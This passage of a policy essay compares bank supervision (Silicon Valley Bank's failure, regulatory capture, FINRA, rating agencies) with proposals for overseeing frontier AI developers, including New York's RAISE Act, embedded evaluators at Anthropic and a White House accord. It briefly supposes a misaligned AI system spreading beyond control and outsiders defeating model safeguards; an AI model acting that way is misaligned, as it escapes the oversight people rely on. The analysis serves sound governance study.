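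Companies would also have a reason to manipulate the scores. Banks have reduced their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions for their own models. Under the latest international rules, a bank's own figure therefore cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables for AI, with outside audits. But these tables would at first be mostly guesswork, while the standard calculation for banks is based on long experience of which loans go bad.

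Mehta wants to try the system in exercises, such as a simulated theft by an employee, and compare the response with what happens now. It is also unclear whether the two American agencies could do the job, since neither has the power to demand reports on AI incidents. Mehta acknowledges the objection that the framework could give false assurance by importing "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make banking's tools work, and replies that the pilot would treat the measures as something to test and correct. That is a good answer for a pilot, but it would be a poor one for a law that let a company expand a model's use because its score was high enough.

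### Agreed measures, long records and public support

Examiners may disagree about what a loan is worth, but they all measure losses in money, and accountants can check that a bank's assets equal its debts plus its capital. As Mehta says, there is no similar equation for auditing AI capability. The harms from AI also differ too much in kind for a supervisor to add them up, such as stolen data and an increased risk of a biological attack, and subtract the total from a buffer.

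Banks also have long records of losses. The Fed can estimate credit card losses in a recession because it has seen how borrowers behaved in earlier ones. AI developers have only a few years of incidents, many of them involving models they have since replaced. AI capabilities can change within weeks, while a lending boom usually takes years to build, so an AI supervisor has less time to notice that an old estimate no longer applies.

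The remaining difference is that banks receive public support. The government insures their deposits and the Fed lends to them when they need cash, which makes it easier for them to attract depositors. In return, banks accept close supervision. The government has its own money at risk, and it can threaten to end a bank's deposit insurance. An AI developer that lost its government contracts might be much poorer, but it could probably keep operating.

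Public support also helps contain a crisis that supervisors failed to prevent. A central bank can lend enough to stop a run on a sound bank, but Mehta points out that nothing equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system that has started to spread. Supervisors therefore have to prevent AI crises more reliably than banking crises, even though they have worse measurements to work with.

Governments don't need such a bargain to justify oversight. They inspect aircraft makers and drug factories without insuring their customers' money. But without the bargain, an AI supervisor would need a law that spells out its powers, such as the power to suspend a developer's licence. Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from some lawsuits is perhaps the closest AI equivalent. It has a similar drawback, because a developer with legal protection has less reason to worry about how customers misuse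 its models, just as insured depositors have little reason to watch their bank.

### Does poor measurement make supervision more necessary?

Supporters of supervision can reply that the lack of measures helps their case. If officials could measure a model's danger as well as they measure a bank's capital, they could write a limit into a rule and would need much less discretion. Bank examiners already judge many things that have no agreed unit, such as whether a board hears about problems in time.

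This is right about what a rule can do, but it leaves out how numbers also restrain the supervisor. When a bank examiner says a bank is in trouble, the bank can point to its capital and its losses, and later events will often show who was right. If an AI supervisor delays a release for six months and nothing bad happens, the delay may have prevented a disaster or achieved nothing, and the company has no good way to show which. A timid supervisor who approved everything would be just as hard to catch until something went wrong.

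Poor measurement, like uncertainty about AI's harms, is therefore a better reason to give supervisors a right to information than a power to stop releases. Supervisors could build a case for that power by writing down forecasts before each release, such as how often outsiders will defeat the safeguards in the first three months, and checking them afterwards. After a few dozen releases, legislators would have some basis for deciding whether to trust the supervisors' judgement.

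## How bank supervision has failed, and the lessons for AI

Bank supervisors have missed dangers altogether, noticed them but done too little, and gone easy on firms out of loyalty or self-interest. Some crises involved more than one of these failures. The remedies differ, because better data would help supervisors who can't see a problem but not those who already know about it and hesitate.

### Banks examined one at a time before 2008

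Before the 2008 crisis, examiners focused on whether each bank was sound on its own, so they paid too little attention to the similar mortgage investments that many banks had bought. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied bank supervision repeatedly since then. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) says that regulators had "struggled, and often failed" to limit the risks from large, interconnected institutions.

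According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019), supervisors had found underlying risks at the big banks that failed, but had not always acted on them.

Regulators responded to the crisis with stress tests and more horizontal examinations. An AI supervisor could easily copy the horizontal examination because there are few frontier developers. It might ask all of them in the same month what their agents can reach on the internet, and who would notice if the agents began exchanging messages. It would be harder to think of such questions before something goes wrong.

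### The warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. When money poured into start-ups, they deposited it there, and the bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term mortgage bonds, which were safe from default but would lose value if interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, against 41 percent at comparable banks. Accounting rules let the bank value most of its bonds at roughly what it had paid for them, so its capital ratio looked healthy, at 12 percent against an average of 10 percent.

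The bank failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr. The review makes it possible to follow what examiners knew and when:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity strong |
| July 2021 | Handed the bank to a new team for large banks |
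| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent |
| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank's management and planned a confidential agreement |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | Warned senior Fed officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession |
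| March 2023 | Still had the agreement in draft when the bank failed |

Supervisors underestimated how quickly such similar depositors might leave together and how badly the bond strategy could go wrong, but they had noticed many of the bank's problems. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, the oldest from June 2019. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says that was about three times as many as its peers had. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners also saw weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but issued no finding until November 2022.

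The Federal Reserve review gives several reasons for the delay. In late 2021 the new team considered a failing grade for governance but held back, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier and officials thought there was still too little evidence for a downgrade. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. In 2021 staff had warned the bank to expect an agreement on its information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. The agreement planned in August 2022 had to pass through several offices at the Fed and a state regulator, and was still unfinished 205 days after the downgrade.

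The review also blames the Fed's decision to raise the size at which banks face tougher supervision. The American Action Forum puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's interest-rate increases.

Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) offered a different explanation, that examiners had drifted into "management consulting" and needed to concentrate on core financial risks. The open findings partly support this. About 13 of the 31 concerned information technology, data or cybersecurity, and only one was specifically about interest rates. But six concerned liquidity, a core financial risk, and had been open for 16 months when depositors ran. Examiners with a narrower focus might have issued those six sooner, but the bank would still have needed a reason to fix the problems quickly.

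An AI supervisor could set the consequences of missed deadlines in advance. For example, a developer that left an urgent finding open for 30 days might be barred from giving its agents new permissions unless a senior official waived the restriction in writing. Someone would then have to justify not acting, whereas the staff supervising Silicon Valley Bank had to build a case for acting. But examiners might hesitate to call a finding urgent if they knew that a mistaken one would halt a company's work.

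### $42 billion in a day

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. The next day, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and the bank ended the day with a cash balance of minus $958 million, as Fortune (2023) reported. That evening and the following morning, the bank told supervisors it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. The two days' withdrawals would have equalled about two thirds of its assets. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

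In the 2008 run on Washington Mutual, customers withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days, according to JD Supra, which cites the California regulator's own report. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew money about 25 times as fast.

By 9 March it was too late for supervisory findings and meetings. Officials could still close the bank and hand it to the FDIC, and they did so within two days of the announcement because the law had long specified who could do it and what would happen next. An AI supervisor would need a similarly well-established legal power to order a shutdown, as well as the drills that Hughes proposes.

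Even that may be too slow, because a fast attack could be over before any official heard of it. The supervisor would therefore have to help mainly by checking the developer's own alarms and controls beforehand.

The bank's weaknesses, unlike the run, had built up over more than a year. Customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion during 2022. Some AI dangers may also develop slowly, for instance if a company skips tests or gives its agents more access than they need. Supervisors have a reasonable chance of catching these, provided they insist on repairs faster than the bank's supervisors, who took 16 months.

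### Capture through jobs and money

The Fed's review attributes the failure mainly to caution and slow procedures. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, because it means officials serve the firm at the public's expense. The crudest kind is material capture, in which officials gain money or a job by being lenient.

Agencies that depend on fees can also want to please the firms that pay them, as GAO (2019) points out in a summary of its work on the OCC. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) describes the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished, as perhaps the worst offender before 2008. The agency seemed to attract fee-paying institutions by promising light regulation, and it let one lender, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection so that the lender's finances looked better than they were.

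The best evidence on staff leaving for bank jobs comes from GAO's longer report on the OCC. From 2015 to 2017, 86 employees leaving for banks or related firms completed a questionnaire about the move, and 59 of them had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials. When examiners join a bank they recently examined, the OCC is supposed to check their work for signs of favouritism. It did 16 checks and found a possible ethics violation in one. In three other cases it did no check, although the employees had worked on matters involving their new employer within the past year.

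One suspicious case in 16 does not suggest widespread corruption, but the checks were limited by what the files recorded. GAO read the papers from three examinations and found no record of how the teams had reached their decisions. In two of the three, examiners had proposed MRAs that the final letters left out. OCC policy also required staff to delete earlier drafts, so the first eight versions of one letter were gone.

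Some examiners told GAO that bankers occasionally bypassed them and spoke to OCC executives, who did not have to keep a record of the conversation. Three examinations are too few to generalise from, and there may be innocent explanations, such as a bank correcting a factual mistake before the final letter. GAO showed that capture at the OCC would be hard to detect, but not that it was common. The OCC accepted one of GAO's nine recommendations and rejected five.

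### Cultural capture

Officials can also favour an industry without hoping to gain anything. Kwak, a law professor, calls this cultural capture and describes three ways it can happen: people tend to trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to those with higher status, and avoid upsetting those they meet often.

Each has some support from experiments. Participants give more money to members of their own group even when researchers form the groups on trivial grounds. In a bargaining game, players made better offers to people labelled "stars" after a quiz, although the labels were effectively random. A study of supermarket cashiers found that their speed depended on the colleagues who could watch them from behind, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues.

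The same effects are harder to show among regulators. Kwak describes a meeting in 2010, when officials from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company. Someone from the agency that regularly supervised the company was also there, and replied "No, I'm one of you" when an executive mistook them for a visitor from the bureau.

A ProMarket interview with Kwak recounts two cases from the New York Fed. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to examine its supervision. Beim reported that a number of people thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference". Later an examiner, Carmen Segarra, secretly recorded a superior urging her to change her conclusion that Goldman Sachs had no policy on conflicts of interest.

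Kwak admits that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove. Many regulators before 2008 sincerely believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and respectable economists agreed with them, so a bad outcome doesn't show that the industry had captured them. Research has not settled the matter either. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms.

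### Do the remedies work?

The usual remedy is to move examiners between banks. The OCC limits the head of each large-bank team to five years at a bank and the team leaders below that level to ten. But those team leaders can stay for ten more years by switching to another subject at the same bank. Bringing in new examiners had mixed results at Silicon Valley Bank. The team that took over in 2021 soon found serious weaknesses in areas its predecessors had rated satisfactory, but it needed months to learn about the bank and was reluctant to contradict the earlier team.

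Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do after they leave. An OCC examiner who led the supervision of a large bank may not take a paid job at that bank for one year, but most other examiners can. A separate rule bars the highest-paid staff from lobbying the OCC for a year, but lets them work for a bank immediately. Wider bans would prevent more conflicts of interest, but GAO warns that they would also make fewer people willing to become examiners.

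Examinations across several firms make a lenient supervisory team easier to notice, because colleagues can compare its firm with the others. The Fed used these examinations only for larger banks, so they did not help at Silicon Valley Bank while it was growing fastest.

If several agencies supervise a firm, an industry should have to capture all of them. But sharing supervision can also slow it down. Silicon Valley Bank's draft agreement was delayed partly because both its federal and state supervisors had to review it. Agencies can also compete to be lenient if firms can choose between them, as the Office of Thrift Supervision apparently did.

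The value of outside review depends on who does it. The Fed's staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022, the year before Silicon Valley Bank failed, but they had taken part in that supervision themselves. GAO was more independent and more critical, but the OCC could reject its advice. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reported that in 2017 the head of the OCC cancelled the agency's plan to move examiners out of banks' offices.

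There is little evidence on whether these remedies make supervisors tougher. GAO mainly checked whether the OCC had sensible policies and followed them, which is easier than measuring the policies' effect. Some of the remedies are cheap enough to adopt anyway. For example, the Fed's scheduling software warns managers when they assign an examiner who has a conflict of interest, while the OCC relied on employees to disclose conflicts themselves.

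### Experts, pay and dependence on the companies

The conditions for regulatory capture look worse in AI than in banking. Few people understand how to train and test frontier models, and many of them have worked at the same handful of companies. A new supervisor might be examining former colleagues while hoping to work with them again. In 2018 the OCC's lobbying rule applied to anyone earning $164,004 or more, well under half of what Anthropic now reportedly advertises for entry-level staff.

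Kwak told ProMarket that cultural capture is most likely when an industry is very technical and people see it as the future, and AI fits both descriptions. As a subject gets more complex, officials are less able to judge arguments themselves and have to rely more on trust in the person making them. Companies can also shape the information that supervisors use. When Silicon Valley Bank's own risk models gave bad results, the bank responded partly by changing the assumptions, and an AI company could similarly choose favourable tests.

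Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. An AI agency might similarly attract people who worry about AI. They would be less likely to defer to companies on safety, but they might see danger in harmless models, or too readily trust a company whose safety team shared their views.

The government could afford to pay supervisors during longer cooling-off periods. If 13 of 126 supervisors left each year, paying each of them $400,000 for a year would cost about $5 million. Rotating examiners between developers is more awkward, because an examiner who moves from one developer to its closest rival still knows the first company's secrets.

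### Keeping secrets

Bank supervisors also hold valuable secrets, which sometimes leak. American Banker mentions a former Goldman employee who admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the New York Fed. Such a leak can embarrass a bank or give a rival an advantage, but a leak of model weights would be worse because the thief would have a working copy of the model, could remove its safeguards, and could not be made to return every copy.

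Keeping the weights on the developer's computers would reduce that danger, but a list of unresolved findings would also be worth stealing. Several of the findings about Silicon Valley Bank concerned weak control over who could log in to its systems. A foreign intelligence service could use a similar list for an AI developer to decide which weaknesses to exploit first.

Having examiners work at the company to protect its secrets conflicts with one of the remedies for capture, because they also spend more time with its staff. A reasonable compromise would be for examiners to handle only weights and security details on site and do the rest of their work elsewhere.

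### A mission that keeps growing

Once an agency has inspectors inside AI companies, politicians will be tempted to give it other problems to solve, such as bias, privacy, copyright, children's use of chatbots and lost jobs. These are real concerns, but most don't require continuous access inside the companies, and each would leave inspectors less time for the most dangerous risks. The Fed's review suggests that Silicon Valley Bank may have received too little attention partly because supervisors had new subjects to cover, such as cybersecurity and financial technology. Between 2016 and 2022, the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

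A law could limit the AI supervisor to a few severe harms and leave the rest to other agencies, but it should not limit too tightly what evidence the supervisor can consider. Poor control over passwords, a secondary matter at Silicon Valley Bank, could let someone steal an AI developer's model weights.

### Capture compared with other forms of regulation

Supporters of supervision can fairly reply that most of these problems would remain without it. An agency that writes safety rules also has to recruit from a small pool of experts and rely on companies for information. One that approves models before release would need many of the same secrets as a supervisor. Any AI regulator's mission could expand. And because supervisors can ask follow-up questions, they are probably harder to mislead than officials who only read reports.

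The reply is less convincing when the concern is regulatory capture. Supervisors meet the same people for years, have wide discretion and do most of their work in private. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges that they can wield real power with limited accountability. Outsiders may never learn that an examiner dropped a finding, whereas critics can read a weak published rule and object to it.

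An AI supervisor should therefore have to keep a record of every proposed finding, the reason for any it drops, and a note of each conversation between its leaders and the company. An outside auditor with security clearance could read a sample each year. This would make examiners more careful about what they write down and create another set of sensitive records that could be stolen, but it would give the auditor many more records than GAO found at the OCC.

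## Who would do the supervising: a public agency, an industry body or hired evaluators

A public agency could adopt those record-keeping rules fairly easily. But most of the American plans that advanced in 2026 would give supervision to private organisations, and some would let the AI companies choose their own overseer. The plans differ in who appoints and pays the overseer, what it may see without the company's consent, and what it can make the company do.

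### New York's AI office

The federal government has no office like the one Hughes proposes, which would place resident supervisors at every frontier developer. New York has come closest with its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act creates a frontier AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

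The department is a sensible place for the office. It already examines companies and handles their confidential reports, it has enforced cybersecurity rules for banks since 2017, and it recovers its costs from the firms it supervises. The governor appoints its head, so no AI company has a say in the choice.

But the Act is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report a serious incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it happened. If a developer fails to report or makes false statements, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Legislators dropped an earlier clause that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An official who reads an alarming report can ask questions but has no clear power to delay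 the model's release.

The reports could still be valuable, particularly those about models the public never sees. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York share confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

California passed a similar law in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The paper recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, because a state that can't run or commission its own tests has to take much of the evidence on trust.

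### Could a federal agency be independent?

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks a federal AI regulator would be too close to the White House. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) reads the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as leaving the Federal Reserve as the only federal agency that doesn't answer to the president. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A president who can dismiss the agency's leaders could use it to reward one developer and punish another.

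This is a problem for Hughes, who wants an independent body. But bank supervision has long functioned with officials whom the president can remove. The OCC is part of the Treasury, and presidents could dismiss its head well before the 2026 decision. Conti-Brown and Werbach would also accept presidential removal of the leaders of the AI agency they propose.

Banking has a safeguard that a single AI agency would lack. If a president told the OCC to ignore a big bank's problems, the Fed would still supervise the bank's parent company. For AI, the nearest substitute is a state office like New York's, whose head the president can't dismiss. That is a reason for Congress to be careful about overriding state laws when it writes a federal one.

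### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Brokers fund it through fees. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join, and this gives FINRA much of its power. It writes rules of conduct, inspects members' books and takes testimony from their employees. It can fine firms and bar brokers from the industry, including brokers who refuse to answer its questions.

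The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. For the same reason, an AI industry body that could ban a company's models would probably need a government agency to review its decisions.

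Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body of this kind on 14 July 2026. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by two former government AI officials and a colleague, describes the plan. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

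Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Gadinis, the Treasury wants the proposed body to report to a Treasury official. The SEC has overseen FINRA and its predecessor since the 1930s, while the Treasury would have to build its oversight from scratch. A single official is also easier for a president to pressure than a commission.

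Hassabis's plan would create an AI industry body that is structured like FINRA but supervises differently. FINRA examines brokers year after year, whether or not they are launching anything. The proposed body would mostly test finished models shortly before release, so it would have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. An industry body could examine developers continuously, but the plan would need to add this.

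If FINRA loses a member, thousands of others still pay fees. An AI body might have only six members, and a developer that supplied a quarter of the budget could seriously damage it by leaving. Compulsory membership would best protect the body from that threat, but under Hassabis's plan it would come last.

Self-regulation has also gone wrong in finance. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was responsible for policing the dealers, who had great influence over it. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to act on signs of the problem and made it spend $100 million over five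 years on better enforcement.

The case supports both sides. An industry body neglected its duty for years, but a public agency with authority over it eventually forced it to improve. Without that agency, investors would have had to rely on the dealers to reform themselves.

### The Council on Foreign Relations' advice

The Council on Foreign Relations article accepts a FINRA-style body as a reasonable starting point and focuses on its design. FINRA's board has more public governors than industry ones, to limit industry influence. The article warns that this may not be enough, because public governors can acquire conflicts of interest and gradually shift the board's priorities.

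An industry body for AI would also face problems that have no close parallel at FINRA. The results of a test that shows how a model breaks into power stations would need to be kept secret. If the government classified them, the body could not publish them, and staff without security clearance could not read them. If the body avoided the subject, the United States might learn about the danger from an adversary. Allied governments may also hesitate to accept standards from an American body funded by AI companies.

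The article mainly recommends separating three jobs: writing the standards, building the testing equipment, and carrying out the evaluations. Funding for the standards, which define what counts as safe and as tested, should come only from outside the industry. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its AI benchmarks. Industry money can do the least harm there because, although a company that pays for a tool may still influence what it measures, outsiders can inspect a tool more easily than a private discussion about where to set a limit.

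Separation doesn't solve the problem of access, because even an independent evaluator with excellent standards would still need the developer's permission. According to the article, developers currently decide what outsiders may see, usually for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement.

### Written standards and outside auditors

Gadinis wants an independent board to write standards for AI companies' safety procedures and private auditors to verify that each developer meets them, with no government role in the daily work. The companies already have safety plans, review committees and internal tests, but nobody independent checks that they follow their own procedures.

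The model is the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write common standards, and the profession ran it for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 the committee became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

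This history shows that a private body can become fairly independent of the industry that created it, but the change took 28 years and came only after a government agency withheld something the body wanted. AI developers would need a similar reason to accept a board they didn't control.

Auditing is the weaker part of the comparison. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002, under the SEC, to inspect the auditors of public companies. American accounting therefore relies more on government authority than Gadinis's sketch suggests. Without agreed measures like those accountants use, an AI auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it had promised, but would find it much harder to judge whether those tests were good enough.

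### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and on 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture's staff would attack the newest models to find their weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic would pay for the work directly, though it said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not exist yet.

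Anthropic's share comes to about $200 million a year. At the $400,000 salary used earlier for AI supervisors, that would pay for 500 people, so a lack of money is not what keeps developers from admitting outsiders. Making evaluators independent is harder than funding them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) lists financial and operational independence from the developer among the things evaluators need. It is hard to see how Accenture fits that requirement, since it receives money from Anthropic and is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

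METR is a better test of the idea. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and decides what falls into those categories.

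Its first results came out on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work that began in August, before Amodei's essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The estimate matters for judging how quickly the risks may grow, and an outsider could hardly have made it from published information.

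The public can't check much of it, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe in general terms what it had to leave out.

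Bank examiners also keep their evidence secret, but secrecy weakens them less because an examiner who is convinced of a problem can order the bank to fix it without convincing anyone else. An embedded evaluator's main power is publicity, so each redaction reduces its already limited influence.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. This is good evidence that an evaluator working inside a company can disagree with it in public. However, METR could only publish its opinion, while a bank-style examiner could also have told Anthropic to act as if the models had crossed the threshold.

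Before METR's results appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small, its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. METR has acknowledged the social ties and said that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the rules on auditors' independence would probably disqualify METR.

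The objection about size is right. Two and a half people is about an eighth of the New York Fed's average team for a large financial firm. The objection about independence is only partly right. METR takes no payment from Anthropic except free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. The public disagreement over the threshold is also some evidence of independence. But METR needs access to do this kind of work, so it has to keep Anthropic willing to grant it. If METR ever softened a finding for that reason, outsiders probably wouldn't notice.

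In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. It now has much deeper access but still has no authority. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### The White House Accord

Most of the industry has promised weaker oversight. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator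 to check them again, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

Large banks organise their own risk management in much the same way, with business managers, a risk department and internal auditors each checking the work of the one before. A government supervisor then checks whether the whole arrangement works, whereas under the Accord the company's own board makes the final check. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord creates no legal duties, although it states that legislation may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

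The Accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A published timetable for technical safety controls |
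| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of the independent board committee, if possible |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors are supposed to check, and each company will write its own standards. As Stan notes, the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. The deadlines will at least reveal whom each company hires, and a company that chose a firm with no experience of testing AI would attract criticism.

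Different methods will also make the results hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns in EconoTimes that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two auditors could write very different reports on similar models because one tested the model alone and the other tested it with that software.

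### The FRONTIER Act

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would give outside evaluation legal force, though developers would still hire the evaluators from among those the government certified. Certification would keep out firms that lack the necessary skills. If the government could also withdraw certification, evaluators would risk losing it by being lenient. But a developer could still avoid certified evaluators known for being strict. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

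### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Hughes, the Council on Foreign Relations and others compare developer-paid evaluators to the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank needed a high rating to sell the bonds it had made from thousands of mortgages. It could show them to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. An agency that insisted on a lower rating lost the fee, and a few banks provided much of this business. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

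AI evaluation has some of the same features. The product is complicated, and the evaluator relies heavily on information from the company that wants a good result. There are also only half a dozen developers, so losing one client could ruin a specialist firm.

The usual reply is that inspected companies often pay for their own inspections. Banks pay the OCC, and companies pay the accountants who audit them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, also distrusts the rating-agency model and would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Its customers include the manufacturers whose products it tests, yet its mark is widely trusted. Insurers backed it when it started in 1894 because they lost money when faulty wiring caused fires, and they would soon have noticed if it approved dangerous products.

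This reply shows that payment alone doesn't make an inspector unreliable. A national bank pays the OCC but can't switch examiners without changing its charter. The rating agencies' clients could switch to a competitor, and that probably did more harm than the fees. Fast feedback also helps, but AI evaluators will get it only for common failures, such as users getting past a model's safeguards, and not for rare catastrophes.

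Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so banks wanted high ratings even if they doubted them. No comparable benefit yet depends on an AI evaluator's approval. Developers would have much more reason to look for a lenient evaluator if approval became a condition of release, as Hassabis proposes, or protected them from lawsuits, as Ball proposes.

The best remedy is to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain bonds. The final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Assigning evaluators would be simpler for AI because there are so few developers. They could all pay into one fund, and a public body could assign each of them a certified evaluator for a fixed term. This would fit easily into the FRONTIER Act's certification system, and Anthropic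 says it would prefer pooled funding.

### Which of a bank examiner's powers each design has

| Power of a bank examiner | Hughes's federal office | New York's office | FINRA-style body | Evaluators at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See internal records without the firm's consent | Yes, if Congress grants it | Only what the law makes developers report | Only if membership is compulsory | No |
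| Watch the firm continuously | Yes | No | Not in Hassabis's plan | Yes, while access lasts |
| Order the firm to fix a weakness | If Congress grants it | No | Only if membership is compulsory | No |
| Stop a product or activity | If Congress grants it | No | Releases only, once review is compulsory | No |
| Keep the job if the firm objects | Yes | Yes | Depends on the board and funding | No |

The ability to publish their findings gives the evaluators at Anthropic one advantage over bank examiners. An auditor hired under the Accord may lack this advantage, since the auditor reports to the company's own directors.

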